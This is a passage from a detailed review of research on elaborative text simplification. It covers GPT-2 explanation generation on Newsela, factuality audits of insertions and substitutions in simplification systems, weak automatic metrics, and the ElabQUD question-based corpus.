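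Srikanth and Li used a program to match the sentences of each simplified article with those of the original. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues had developed the method for a different purpose in *Discourse Level Factors for Sentence Deletion in Text Simplification* (2019). It turns each sentence into a vector of 700 numbers and compares two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Two sentences match if the cosine is above 0.94, or above 0.47 when an editor has split one sentence into several.

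A program found no match in the original for 6,207 of 54,892 simplified sentences. Experts labelled a few hundred examples in two pilot rounds, and then crowd workers took over. The annotators checked 4,178 of the unmatched sentences to see whether the relevant part of the original contained the same content. They confirmed 1,299 sentences, or 31%, as elaborations. The program had therefore missed a match for many of the others, so the human check was necessary.

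The program also made the opposite mistake, and nobody checked for that. Zhong and colleagues found that it tended to match too many sentences and was 72% accurate on articles that people had aligned by hand. Its matches implied that editors dropped 27% of the original sentences when writing for elementary schools, compared with 45% in the hand alignment. An explanation often repeats words from the sentence it explains, so the program could easily have matched some explanations to the original, and the annotators would not have seen them.

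Even allowing for this, explanations are rare. The 1,299 explanations make up 2.4% of the simplified sentences. If the unmatched sentences that nobody annotated contain them at the same rate, the total would be about 1,930, or 3.5%, which is one or two in an article of 57 sentences. A program that never explained anything would therefore match the editor's choice for more than 96% of sentences. A model trained on these articles should learn to add explanations about as rarely as the editors did, and with greedy decoding it might never add one. This is probably a large part of why end-to-end models seldom explain, although Srikanth and Li did not train one to test this.

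### Contextual specificity

The annotators also rated how much each elaboration depends on the surrounding document, which Srikanth and Li call its contextual specificity. The table shows the number of elaborations at each level and a paraphrased example from *Elaborative Simplification*.

| Contextual specificity | What the passage is about | What the editor added | Elaborations |
|---|---|---|---|
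| Low | A woman who was inspired to get her GED | A GED is equal to a high school diploma and is for adults who could not finish high school | 406 |
| Medium | The National Mall, a stretch of parks and museums in Washington | Millions of tourists visit it every year | 423 |
| High | Claudia, who attends two schools a year and gets lower grades at one of them | Switching schools makes learning harder, and children like Claudia can easily fall behind | 470 |

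The explanation of a GED would fit any article that mentions one. The sentence about tourists would be true in any article, but here it introduces the news that there is "an extra reason to go" that October. The sentence about Claudia is a conclusion based on her grades and would make little sense in another article.

About 69% of the elaborations had medium or high specificity, so a system that looked up definitions could have supplied only about a third of all the elaborations, even if it always chose the right meaning. This figure is much better evidence of a dictionary's limits than the single example of the tightrope walker.

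However, contextual specificity does not measure how much a writer needs to know. The addition about Claudia is highly specific to its article, but a writer could work it out from the article with a little common sense, and some readers would say the article already implies it. The addition that there are no nets below the tightrope is also highly specific, but the editor had to know a fact about those performances, so a model is much more likely to get it wrong.

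### How GPT-2 wrote its explanations

Srikanth and Li used GPT-2, a decoder-only model that OpenAI released in 2019. They first fine-tuned it on the simplified Newsela articles, excluding those reserved for testing. That is, they continued training the pretrained model on this smaller collection of children's articles by having it predict the next word. GPT-2 could learn the articles' short sentences and plain vocabulary, but nothing in the training text marked which sentences were explanations.

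For each test, the researchers cut an article off just before an elaboration and had GPT-2 write the next sentence. They tried three kinds of context:

- the two simplified sentences before the elaboration
- the four simplified sentences before it
- the two simplified sentences, together with the corresponding passage of the original article

*Elaborative Simplification* also compared three ways of choosing the words. In an illustration using a passage about DNA, the model gives "building" a probability of 0.3, "most" 0.2 and "part" 0.1 after "DNA is the". Greedy decoding therefore writes "DNA is the building block of life", while top-k sampling could also begin "DNA is the most" or "DNA is the part".

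Srikanth and Li made the sampling less random by setting the temperature to 0.45. Before drawing a word, the model raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 therefore favours words that were already likely. If k were 3 in the DNA example, the three words would have chances of 50%, 33% and 17% without this adjustment, and 67%, 27% and 6% at a temperature of 0.45.

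The third method used contextual specificity. The researchers sampled three candidate sentences, one at each level of specificity, and kept the one whose level matched that of the editor's sentence. To judge the candidates, they trained a classifier based on BERT, a pretrained language model. Given only an elaboration, the classifier chose the right level 57% of the time, compared with 36% for always answering "high". It did well on obvious wording, such as "A is B" for a definition, and worst on elaborations of medium specificity.

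### What the scores measure

GPT-2 got its best BLEU scores after training on whole simplified articles. Srikanth and Li also tested it without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on the elaborations alone. They attribute the lower scores of the version fine-tuned on elaborations to its much smaller training set. The table gives BLEU-1 scores for these two weaker versions. BLEU-1 counts the single words an output shares with the editor's sentence.

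| Training | Context | Greedy | Top-k | Selected by specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Two simplified sentences | 12.5 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
| No fine-tuning | Two, plus the original | 12.2 | 9.8 | 10.9 |
| No fine-tuning | Four simplified sentences | 13.5 | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Elaborations only | Two simplified sentences | 20.9 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Elaborations only | Two, plus the original | 11.9 | 12.7 | 14.2 |
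| Elaborations only | Four simplified sentences | 20.2 | 16.9 | 19.0 |

Srikanth and Li acknowledge that BLEU is a weak measure for this task, because two good explanations of the same thing may share hardly any words. Their experiment with BART also casts doubt on BLEU. BART could use the text after the gap as well as the text before it, and with two sentences on each side it scored 21.5, higher than anything in the table. But they found that its sentences were short, used a limited vocabulary and often lacked coherence.

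They therefore asked two expert evaluators to compare outputs from the best-trained version of GPT-2, which was given four simplified sentences as context. For each passage, the evaluators saw a greedy output, a top-k output and one selected by specificity, and picked whichever was most coherent, on topic, plausible and like an elaboration. They could pick several if these were equally good, or none if all were poor. They picked the greedy output 53.2% of the time, the top-k output 44.9% and the one selected by specificity 58.0%.

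Selecting top-k samples by specificity clearly helped, since evaluators chose the selected outputs 13 percentage points more often than ordinary top-k samples. The advantage over greedy decoding was less than five points, a difference that could easily arise by chance with two evaluators. The evaluators were comparing three outputs, so 58.0% does not mean that 58% of the explanations were good enough to publish.

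The result for selection is also an upper bound as far as knowing the right specificity is concerned, because Srikanth and Li used the level that annotators had assigned to the editor's own sentence. A working system would not have that sentence and would have to predict the level from the context. When Srikanth and Li trained a classifier to do this from the four preceding sentences, it was right 46% of the time. With labels that unreliable, the small advantage over greedy decoding might disappear. A better classifier for the candidates, however, could make selection work better than it did here.

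### Explanations that went wrong

One test passage describes butterflies that escape predators by looking like a poisonous species, and mentions that biologists learn about natural selection from such animals. The editor explained the term: "It means that animals that can change will survive." With greedy decoding, GPT-2 called natural selection "a way of thinking about how animals live", which is too vague to be useful. With top-k sampling, it wrote that an animal's chances of survival rise the more closely it resembles another animal. This definition is false, and the model seems to have presented mimicry, the subject of the passage, as the meaning of the term. The output selected by specificity, "a way of thinking about how organisms adapt to change", is the closest of the three, though natural selection is a process and not a way of thinking.

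Counting shared words would rank these outputs in the wrong order. The false definition shares 4 of its 18 words with the editor's sentence (22%), the vague one 2 of 10 (20%) and the best one 2 of 12 (17%). The editor's sentence is not quite right either, because natural selection works through some individuals surviving and reproducing more than others, and no individual animal has to change. A model that reproduced the editor's sentence exactly would get a perfect score for a misleading explanation.

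In a passage about poverty, GPT-2 invented a quotation. This is a worse failure than a poor definition because a quotation attributes particular words to someone, and if nobody said them, it is false even when its content is accurate. The error is to be expected from this training, since news articles contain many quotations and one is a likely continuation after a few sentences about a social problem. The evaluators judged whether an output was plausible, which an invented quotation can be.

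Wu and colleagues, who later added questions to this corpus that its elaborations answer, cite the study as evidence that end-to-end simplification models tend to hallucinate when they elaborate. The study supports this claim only indirectly, because the GPT-2 model that Srikanth and Li used was not an end-to-end simplification model. They also note that their methods do not account for factuality, and they did not count how many of the explanations were false. The bad outputs they present show that a fluent model can produce text that looks like an explanation but explains nothing, though not how often this happens.

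### Why the original article made things worse

The best model was not given the original article, and adding the original lowered the scores. The drop was especially large for the version fine-tuned on elaborations. With greedy decoding, its BLEU-1 fell from 20.9 to 11.9, slightly below the score of GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Its BLEU-2, which also counts shared pairs of words, fell from 6.8 to 2.8. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 57% when given an elaboration alone to 44% when given the original passage as well. Srikanth and Li suggest that the original and simplified texts differ so much in style that joining them makes the input incoherent.

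The model's explanations scored higher on BLEU when it was not given the original article. The annotators had kept only additions whose content was missing from the original, so the original could not have supplied the editor's sentence. It could still have provided information about the people and earlier events, which would have helped the model avoid contradicting the article, but BLEU does not directly measure this. A developer who chose a context by BLEU alone would therefore discard the source, and the model would lose its only means of staying consistent with the full article.

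This also makes GPT-2's failures different from those of a translation system that does not follow its source, such as one that writes about medicine leaflets when translating the Koran. GPT-2 had no source text, only four simplified sentences and what it had learned in training, so it could not check any other fact it added against the article, even when the fact was true.

The experiment tested one way of supplying the original, with a small model and little training data, so it does not show that the original is useless for writing explanations. A stronger model might handle the change of style better, but the original would still not contain the missing facts. Srikanth and Li suggest that explanations of medium and high specificity may need a system that retrieves facts from elsewhere.

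### How to explain and when to explain

Srikanth and Li studied how to write an explanation, but not how to decide when a passage needs one, because every test began at a point where an editor had chosen to explain something. Their GPT-2 therefore could not make some mistakes that an end-to-end system can, such as explaining too often or too rarely, or interrupting a passage that was already clear. Even perfect explanations would not have shown whether the model could put them in the right places.

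Wu and colleagues also left the question of when to add an explanation for later work. Newsela's editors offer one set of answers, but they wrote for a typical child in a given grade, and readers differ. For *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023), Guo, Chang and colleagues asked 11 computer science researchers how familiar they were with terms from 100 abstracts. The more than 10,000 ratings varied widely, even among people in the same subfield. Language models predicted a person's familiarity best when the prompt included that person's publications. If specialists in one subfield need different terms explained, no single set of additions will suit every patient or language learner.

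In some later research, deciding when to explain is a separate step. *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025) prompts a model to predict whether a particular reader needs a definition, background or an example to understand a term. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) instead sets a policy for the whole document. One policy, for language learners, focuses on vocabulary, and another gives more weight to elaboration.

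Another approach is to predict what readers will wonder about. Wu, Mangla and colleagues (2024), in *Which questions should I answer?*, trained a model on 1,766 questions that a text might raise, each rated for how much an answer would help someone understand the text. The articles were more likely to answer the highly rated questions. It would make sense to add an explanation where an article leaves a highly rated question unanswered, but the researchers tested their ratings on news summaries, not simplified text.

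## Counting inserted errors in simplification data and systems, 2021–2022

Srikanth and Li's examples show how generated explanations go wrong, but not how often simplification systems add unsupported content. Devaraj, Wallace and colleagues examined a complete system that rewrites whole paragraphs in *Paragraph-level Simplification of Medical Texts* (2021). They built the Cochrane collection that Flores and Cohan later used to test loss truncation. Each of its 4,459 pairs matches the results and conclusions of a technical abstract with the corresponding part of a plain-language summary. Review authors write the summary from the full review, not the abstract, so it can contain facts that the abstract lacks.

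After fine-tuning on these pairs, BART tended to delete difficult material instead of explaining it. It copied most of its wording from the abstract, which left little room for explanations. About 95% of the words in its output also appeared in the abstract, compared with 56% for the human summaries. For four-word sequences, the figures were 79% and 14%.

One pair concerns tests for precancerous changes of the cervix. The abstract gives the sensitivity of an HPV test (the share of women with such changes who test positive) as 89.9%. The human summary explains that of every 1,000 women screened, about 20 have precancerous changes, and the test finds 18 of them. The figure of 20 comes from outside the abstract, and it makes the percentage much easier to picture. BART's output has no such explanation and contains a serious error. It gives the sensitivity of the conventional Pap test as 96.6%,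 which is the test's specificity (the share of women without such changes who test negative). The correct sensitivity is 62.5%, so a reader would think the Pap test misses about 3 cases in 100 when it misses about 38. Every number in BART's sentence appears in the abstract, so a search for unsupported numbers would not catch the error.

To discourage jargon, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss. Whenever the model's most probable next word was one typical of technical abstracts, the loss grew by

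−w log(1 − p)

where p is the probability the model gave the word and w is larger for more technical words. The penalty is 0.69w when p is 0.5 and 2.30w when p is 0.9, so the model learns not to be confident about jargon. The share of four-word sequences copied from the abstract fell from 79% to 49%, and the output became easier to read by the usual formulas. But a heavier penalty also made hallucinations more likely. This is probably because copying is the safest way to stay faithful, and the penalty discourages it.

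Devaraj and colleagues read the outputs for 40 abstracts. The most common hallucination, with or without the penalty, was the invented "current to" date that Flores and Cohan later used as an example. Devaraj and colleagues did not report how many outputs contained one.

### Three kinds of error

A year later, *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification* (Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues, 2022) counted errors in the references and the output of five systems. It compared each simplified sentence with its source sentence and looked for three kinds of change. Adding "to Alaska" to "I went on a trip last week" is an insertion. Turning "Yesterday I bought a bagel" into "I bought it" is a deletion. Changing the number of cats in a shelter from 100 to 200 is a substitution, as is BART's mistake about the Pap test.

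Every sentence received a separate label for each kind:

- 0 if there was no change or only a trivial one
- 1 if the change was more than trivial but preserved the main idea (called "minor" below)
- 2 if the change lost the main idea ("major")
- −1 if the sentence was gibberish

For brevity, Devaraj and colleagues call all of these changes errors, including ones that would be acceptable in some simplification systems. They note that an insertion can usefully define jargon. But the labels record only how much an insertion changes the sentence, so a correct definition of "artery" and a false one could receive the same label.

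Crowd workers labelled the sentence pairs after passing a ten-pair test. Three workers judged each pair, and the label that at least two chose became final. If all three disagreed about one kind of error, the researchers dropped the pair from the count for that kind.

At least two workers agreed on the insertion label for 96% of pairs, but most pairs had no insertion, so agreement would be high even by chance. If three workers each gave a 0 to a random 90% of pairs, at least two would choose 0 for 97% of all pairs. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. For the references, alpha was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions. The insertion rates are therefore usable as rough figures, but the substitution rates are much less certain.

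### What the editors had added

The references came from two collections, Newsela and Wikilarge. Newsela supplied 400 test pairs, all from the simplest version of each article. Wikilarge matches sentences from Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, and its test set has 359 pairs.

In Newsela, 20.2% of the editors' sentences had a minor insertion and 11.1% had a major one, so nearly a third contained something that the source sentence did not. In Wikilarge, the figures were 6.3% and 0.3%. Deletions were far more common, affecting 84% of the Newsela sentences and 22% of the Wikilarge sentences.

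Few of the insertions that Devaraj and colleagues describe look like explanations. Some Newsela editors added "experts said" to a statement when the source sentence mentioned no expert. Others added a phrase about time, such as "When he grew up" before a sentence about parents who could not afford their son's university fees. The insertion that comes closest to an explanation describes a street as "a place where protest marches are held" instead of "a hotbed of dissent". The new wording is easier for a child to understand but narrows the meaning, and the workers labelled it a major insertion.

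Sentence length also suggests that major insertions were seldom explanations. Newsela sentences without an insertion were on average 39% shorter than their sources. Those with a minor insertion were only 19% shorter, as expected if the editor had added a few words, but those with a major insertion were 38% shorter, which suggests that the new content mostly replaced the old.

### Facts that moved from a neighbouring sentence

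Many of these insertions may be facts from elsewhere in the original article, because Newsela's editors rewrite whole articles and sometimes move a fact from one sentence to the next. Suppose that an article introduces a biologist called Maria Lopez and continues, "She studies bats." An editor might drop the introduction and write, "Maria Lopez, a biologist, studies bats." This adds nothing to the article, but a program that builds sentence pairs would probably match the new sentence with "She studies bats", and a worker who saw only this pair would count the name and the profession as insertions.

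Devaraj and colleagues recognised the problem but did not measure it. *Elaborative Simplification* hints at its size, as annotators who could read the surrounding passage confirmed only 31% of the unmatched sentences as additions. If the same share applied here, about 10% of the Newsela sentences, rather than 31%, would contain something new to the article. This is a very rough guide, because *Elaborative Simplification* examined whole sentences without a match, while Devaraj and colleagues examined parts of matched sentences.

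An earlier count, in *Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification* (2020), has the same problem. Three volunteers checked simplifications of 30 Newsela sentences for details that were wrong or that the source sentence did not imply. They found an average of 0.77 such details in each version by professional editors, compared with 0.20 to 0.47 for four neural systems. The paper calls these details "false information", but the editors are unlikely to have introduced more falsehoods than the neural networks of the time. The paper attributes the editors' high score to their simplifying whole documents.

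Pairing sentences also excludes real explanations. The definition of "artery" that an editor added to the mummy article has no counterpart in the original, so a program that pairs sentences by similarity is likely to leave it out. A model trained on the pairs then cannot learn from it, and an audit of the pairs cannot count it. Sentence-level collections may therefore exaggerate how often editors add something within a sentence while omitting most of the explanations that take up a whole one. Another reason sentence-level systems explain so little is that their training data contains few complete explanations.

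### What the systems added

The five systems represent different designs:

- Dress, a recurrent network trained with rewards for keeping the meaning, simplicity and fluency
- EditNTS, a recurrent network that learns a series of edits to the source sentence
- Access, a transformer without pretraining that takes tags for properties such as length and vocabulary
- ControlTS, which produces candidate sentences partly with grammatical rules and then paraphrases them with a neural model
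- T5, a pretrained transformer that the researchers fine-tuned themselves

The table gives the percentage of sentences with each kind of error. The columns for deletions and substitutions combine minor and major errors.

| Collection | Written by | Minor insertion | Major insertion | Deletion | Substitution | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela | Editors | 20.2 | 11.1 | 83.7 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
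| Newsela | Dress | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 22.4 | 9.5 |
| Newsela | EditNTS | 0.7 | 2.7 | 63.2 | 8.3 | 27.2 |
| Newsela | T5 | 9.6 | 7.0 | 70.6 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Wikilarge | Human references | 6.3 | 0.3 | 21.5 | 7.6 | 2.3 |
| Wikilarge | Dress | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50.8 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Wikilarge | EditNTS | 4.9 | 0.8 | 45.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Wikilarge | T5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 17.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Wikilarge | Access | 8.2 | 0.9 | 40.6 | 26.8 | 1.8 |
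| Wikilarge | ControlTS | 7.8 | 1.7 | 50.4 | 16.8 | 1.7 |

The systems' percentages move in steps of 0.7 to 0.9 points, which suggests that each row covers only about 110 to 150 outputs. T5's 7.0% would then be eight sentences, so differences of two or three points between systems mean very little.

On Newsela, T5 inserted content in 16.6% of its sentences, far more than Dress or EditNTS. T5's output was more fluent than that of these older networks, whose gibberish sentences could not also be labeled as containing insertions. Excluding gibberish still leaves a large gap, with rates of 16.9% for T5 and 4.7% for EditNTS.

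On Wikilarge, only Dress had a lower insertion rate than T5, so T5 is not especially prone to insertions. T5 generated its Newsela sentences by nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, and its Wikilarge sentences by beam search with six partial outputs. Some of the difference between T5's two rates may come from the decoding method rather than the data.

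T5's rate on Newsela was also only about half the editors' 31.3%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Sampling from a model that had learned the editors' habits exactly should match their rate, much as the XSum models matched the journalists'. T5 may have changed the text less overall, since it also deleted less than the editors did. Nucleus sampling could contribute too, because it excludes improbable words and an insertion may begin with one.

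### Learned habits and the models' own errors

If an error is about as common in a system's output as in its references, the system probably learned it from them, but if it is much more common in the output, the model is more likely the cause. Devaraj and colleagues conclude on this basis that the systems learned to delete from the references, but that their substitutions probably reflect a bias of the models.

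Substitutions were more common than in the references for every combination of system and collection except T5 on Wikilarge. The evidence for this is good for Dress on Newsela, which made substitutions in 22.4% of its sentences, compared with 4.6% for the editors. However, T5's excess on Newsela amounts to one or two sentences.

Another weakness of the Wikilarge comparison is that the test references may be cleaner than the training data. *Improving Text Simplification with Factuality Error Detection* (Ma, Seneviratne and Daskalaki, 2022) describes another collection, TurkCorpus, which also has 359 test sentences, simplified by hand. These appear to be the sentences in the audit, since the number matches. If so, people wrote the test references by rewriting a given sentence. The training pairs came from a program that matched text from two encyclopedias. One of those pairs matches a sentence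 about how blood cells take up oxygen with a statement that women have 4.8 million red blood cells per microlitre.

Ma and colleagues searched the Wikilarge training pairs for names, places, organisations and times in the simple sentence that had no close match in the source. Their program flagged 31% of the pairs, but the audit found insertions in under 7% of the test references. The program surely made mistakes, and nobody checked its results by hand, but the gap is wide. Access and ControlTS inserted content in 9% to 10% of their Wikilarge sentences, and they may have learned to do so from training data with far more insertions than the audited references. They may also have learned some of their substitutions from the training data.

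An error analysis of ControlTS on Newsela, which the audit did not cover, provides more evidence that systems learn insertions. *Controllable Text Simplification with Explicit Paraphrasing* (2020) reports hallucinations in 13% of the 200 outputs that the system's developers read. In one article, a woman whose husband was a sergeant became "one of the protesters". Another output added "Scientists say" to the start of a plain statement about sea slugs. The developers classified this sentence under a different error, a vague "these" in place of the slugs' name, but the opening closely resembles the "experts said" that Newsela's editors tend to insert. A model could learn phrases like "one of the protesters" and "Scientists say" from children's news articles.

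### Ten medical paragraphs

The audit also applied its labels to ten outputs from Devaraj and colleagues' 2021 medical system. A linguistics student who co-wrote the paper compared each output with the whole original paragraph, so facts that moved between sentences of the same paragraph should not count as insertions.

Five of the ten paragraphs had an insertion, and one of these insertions was major. In one paragraph, the source mentioned only "methodological limitations", but the system wrote that all the studies were "of poor quality". This is a harsher judgement, although it reads like a plain-language explanation of the technical phrase, and a patient might dismiss sound evidence because of it.

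We cannot compare five in ten paragraphs directly with the rates for single sentences, because a longer text has more chances to contain an error. The system's paragraphs averaged seven or eight sentences. If each sentence independently had an 8% chance of containing an insertion, about half of all eight-sentence paragraphs would contain at least one. The medical result is therefore compatible with a per-sentence rate well below T5's on Newsela, but ten paragraphs are too few to estimate that rate reliably.

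### Measures that miss insertions

Reading outputs is slow, so developers usually rely on automatic scores. Devaraj and colleagues tested how closely several of these scores followed the human labels, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. A good similarity measure should have a strong negative correlation with errors, and a good inconsistency detector should have a strong positive one.

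| Measure | What it checks | Insertions | Deletions | Substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | Words added, kept and deleted, compared with the source and reference | −0.14 to 0.11 | −0.28 to 0.27 | −0.18 to 0.26 |
| Jaccard similarity | Words shared with the source | −0.39 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the source, judged by a neural network | −0.40 | −0.75 | −0.13 |
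| FactCC | Inconsistency with the source, judged by a trained classifier | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| DAE | Inconsistency of each grammatical link between words | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.22 | 0.27 to 0.28 |

Developers could learn almost nothing about insertions from SARI, the most popular score for simplification, because it rewards a system for adding the words that the reference adds. A system would improve its score by adding "experts said" where an editor had added it. When Ma and colleagues reduced the influence of the Wikilarge pairs they had flagged, along with pairs whose simple sentence was harder to read than its source, SARI rose from 42.46 to 43.25 on one test set. The rise does not show whether the system inserted less, and they did not have people read the output.

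BERTScore did best, but a correlation of −0.40 is far too weak for finding insertions in individual sentences. It tracked deletions much better. Some of its apparent success with insertions may come from deletions, because a sentence that has lost most of its original content and gained something else will score low for the deletion alone. Counting shared words worked almost as well as BERTScore and better than FactCC or DAE, both designed to check summaries.

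Devaraj and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa as their own classifier. Their human-labelled training data contained only 104 minor insertions and 40 major ones, so they created artificial examples. They deleted a phrase from a sentence, then treated the shortened version as the source and the full sentence as a simplification with an insertion. They used BERTScore to label each insertion as minor or major, but BERTScore tracks insertions poorly, so the artificial labels share its weaknesses.

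The reported F1 score, which combines the share of real errors that a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 87.9 for sentences without an insertion, 36.6 for minor insertions and 30.4 for major ones. A classifier that found 30% of the major insertions and was right in 30% of its alarms would score 30. This is not good enough to screen medical text, and even a perfect classifier would flag useful definitions along with made-up claims, because the labels do not distinguish them.

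### The claim that simplifiers hallucinate when they elaborate

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing simplification models "do not actively generate elaborations and, when they do, tend to hallucinate", and attributed this to end-to-end training. They cited Srikanth and Li's experiments with GPT-2 and Devaraj and colleagues' 2021 study, but not the 2022 audit, which has better figures on how often systems insert content.

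The first half of the claim is well supported. BART copied most of its words from the abstract and tended to delete content rather than explain it. In the audit, every system except T5 on Newsela inserted content in fewer than one sentence in ten. Few of the insertions that researchers quote, from any system, explain anything.

The second half of the claim is much less certain. Testing it requires knowing what share of a system's explanations are false or beside the point, and neither study reports this. The invented dates in the Cochrane summaries are hallucinations, but they are not attempts to explain. T5's 16.6% is the share of all its Newsela sentences with an insertion, and the audit does not record how many of these insertions were explanations or how many were true. The rate would be the same whether most of the explanations were true or false.

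In discussing the limitations of their work, Wu and colleagues call elaborations hallucinations because the original text does not contain them. This makes the claim true by definition, unless "hallucinate" means adding false or irrelevant statements. They leave separating helpful elaborations from undesirable hallucinations to future work.

The audit is also weak evidence that end-to-end training causes these insertions. ControlTS produces some of its candidates with grammatical rules and chooses among them in a separate step, yet it inserted content about as often as Access, which goes straight from source to output. The systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot rule out an effect of end-to-end training. A better test would give the same model the same passages with and without a separate step for deciding what to explain, then check whether each explanation is true.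 The 2022 labels were too coarse to record the result, but later audits such as *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023) and *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) use finer ones.

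## Treating an explanation as the answer to a question, 2023

Wu and colleagues blamed end-to-end training for the lack of good explanations, so they argued that progress would take "explicit analysis and supervision". Researchers would first find out what editors explain and how, and then train models directly on that information. They proposed treating an explanation as the answer to a question a reader might have at that point in the text. The editor who defined "artery" for children was answering something like "What is an artery?" A program could decide what to explain in one step, by generating such a question, and then answer it in the next.

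### Questions under discussion

The idea comes from linguistic research on what makes texts and conversations coherent. A question under discussion (QUD) is the question, usually unspoken, that a sentence answers given what came before it. Van Kuppevelt (1995) argues in *Discourse structure, topicality and questioning* that the topic of a passage is the question it answers, and that the relation between two passages depends on the relation between their questions.

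Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, compares conversation to a game whose players try to agree on how things are. At any moment they accept certain facts, and every situation compatible with those facts is still possible. A question sorts these possibilities into groups, one for each complete answer, and a relevant statement helps choose among the groups.

Suppose two people know that a shop opens at nine or ten, and that it may or may not sell bread. That leaves four possibilities. The question "When does it open?" divides them into two pairs, one for each opening time, and "At nine" picks one pair. "It sells bread" is also informative, since it eliminates two possibilities, but it eliminates one from each pair and so leaves the opening time as uncertain as before.

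Speakers often leave the question unspoken. Listeners then infer it from what the speaker says and carry on as if it had already come up. Roberts calls this accommodation. Similarly, a reader who finds an unexpected sentence about money in an article on jobs can infer what it is meant to explain.

The theory defines an irrelevant addition to a simplified text fairly exactly, as one that does not help to answer any question the passage has raised. A system that always found the right question would therefore stop adding irrelevant sentences, but it could still add false ones. For example, "At nine" answers the question of when the shop opens even if the shop opens at ten.

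### From question to explanation

Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with an article about New Haven, Connecticut. The simplified version reports that the city's factories have gone, that new companies need workers with more education, and that young people want these jobs but lack the education and skills. The editor then added a sentence that is not in the original article, "Many do not have the money to get the training they need." An annotator phrased the question this sentence answers as "Why don't people acquire the necessary skills?"

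Let C be the sentences before the explanation, q the question and e the explanation. The method has two steps:

1. Generate a question using P(q | C), the probability of each question given the earlier sentences.
2. Generate an explanation using P(e | C, q), the probability of each explanation given those sentences and the chosen question.

In step 1, a model working on the New Haven article might generate the editor's question, "What skills do the companies want?" or "What did the factories make?" Even a correct answer to the last question would lead the article away from its topic. Given the editor's question, the model could produce the sentence about money in step 2, but it could also blame poor schools or a lack of information about courses. The answer about money is right because the next few sentences describe a programme that pays for college, but C ends before them, so the model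 would have to guess.

Splitting the task does not by itself change what a model can express. The probability that an end-to-end model gives to an explanation can always be written as a sum over questions:

P(e | C) = Σ_q P(q | C) P(e | C, q)

Making the question explicit lets people write good questions for a model to learn from, and lets a developer inspect a question and replace it before the model answers. Other researchers have used lists of questions to plan whole documents. Wu and colleagues also suggest that readers could ask the question themselves whenever they want more explanation. This would determine when to explain, which neither the two steps nor Srikanth and Li's tests do.

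### The ElabQUD corpus

To provide the supervision they had called for, Wu and colleagues collected questions for all 1,299 elaborations that Srikanth and Li had found in Newsela. Eight crowd workers qualified by matching experts' answers on six examples. For each elaboration, two workers each wrote a question, and a third did so for 280 of them, for a total of 2,878 questions. The researchers called the collection ElabQUD.

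The workers saw the elaboration along with up to five sentences before it and three after it. They had to write a question that the elaboration answers and that a reader could plausibly ask from the earlier text alone, without giving away the elaboration's content. They also marked the target, which is the words that the elaboration explains. The sentence containing the target was the anchor. In one article, teenagers travel through Mexico to the Rio Grande, and the editor added that the river divides Mexico from the United States. The worker wrote the question "Why is it important for them to reach the Rio Grande?" and marked the river's name as the target.

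Different workers tended to write similar questions about the same elaboration. Two such questions scored 0.54 on average on BERTScore (rescaled so that unrelated sentences score near zero), compared with 0.28 for two random questions from the same article. Workers chose the same anchor 70% of the time (a kappa of 0.61 after correcting for chance), and their targets overlapped 62% of the time. The agreement on anchors is less impressive because the annotation screen highlighted the sentence just before the elaboration, where most anchors were.

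People may not settle on a single question even when they can see the answer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) describes a different test, in which annotators read a text and chose which of three questions it answered. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 76% for a large language model.

An automatic classifier sorted the ElabQUD questions by type. The five most common types cover 84% of them.

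| Type | Share | Example question | What the editor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 34.0% | What do call centers do? | Their workers help people by phone |
| Example | 16.2% | What is an example of one of these parties? | The Democrats are one |
| Consequence | 13.9% | What if he falls? | The tightrope walker has no nets below him |
| Cause | 12.0% | Why are they being unsupportive? | Some countries fear entering another war without the facts |
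| Procedure | 8.1% | How did the drone navigate to the aircraft carrier? | Satellites gave it directions |

Of the questions, 34% are about concepts, which fits the earlier evidence from contextual specificity that a dictionary could supply only about a third of the elaborations. The targets also fit this evidence. 49% of them include a verb, so editors were often explaining an event, such as copying a watermark, and not just a term.

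Words in the targets are also rarer than words in the articles overall, with an average log frequency per million words of 1.72, compared with 2.46. If these are base-10 logarithms, a typical target word occurs about 52 times per million words and a typical article word about 288 times. Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with difficulty, because more than half of the words in targets are nouns, while any article is full of very common words like "the" and "of". Rarity may therefore be a weaker clue to what needs explaining than these averages suggest.

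Two linguists examined how each of 40 sampled elaborations related to the sentence before it. Often the original article had stated a result and left readers to infer the cause, which the editor then spelled out for children.

### Generating questions with and without the answer

The workers had read each elaboration before they wrote its question. A system in actual use cannot do this, because it has to produce the elaboration itself. Wu and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 question generators that received the elaboration with others that did not.

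The answer-shown model was trained on DCQA, a collection of about 22,000 questions. Annotators wrote the questions by treating each sentence of a news article as an answer. The model's input included the editor's elaboration, so it serves as an upper bound and not as a usable system.

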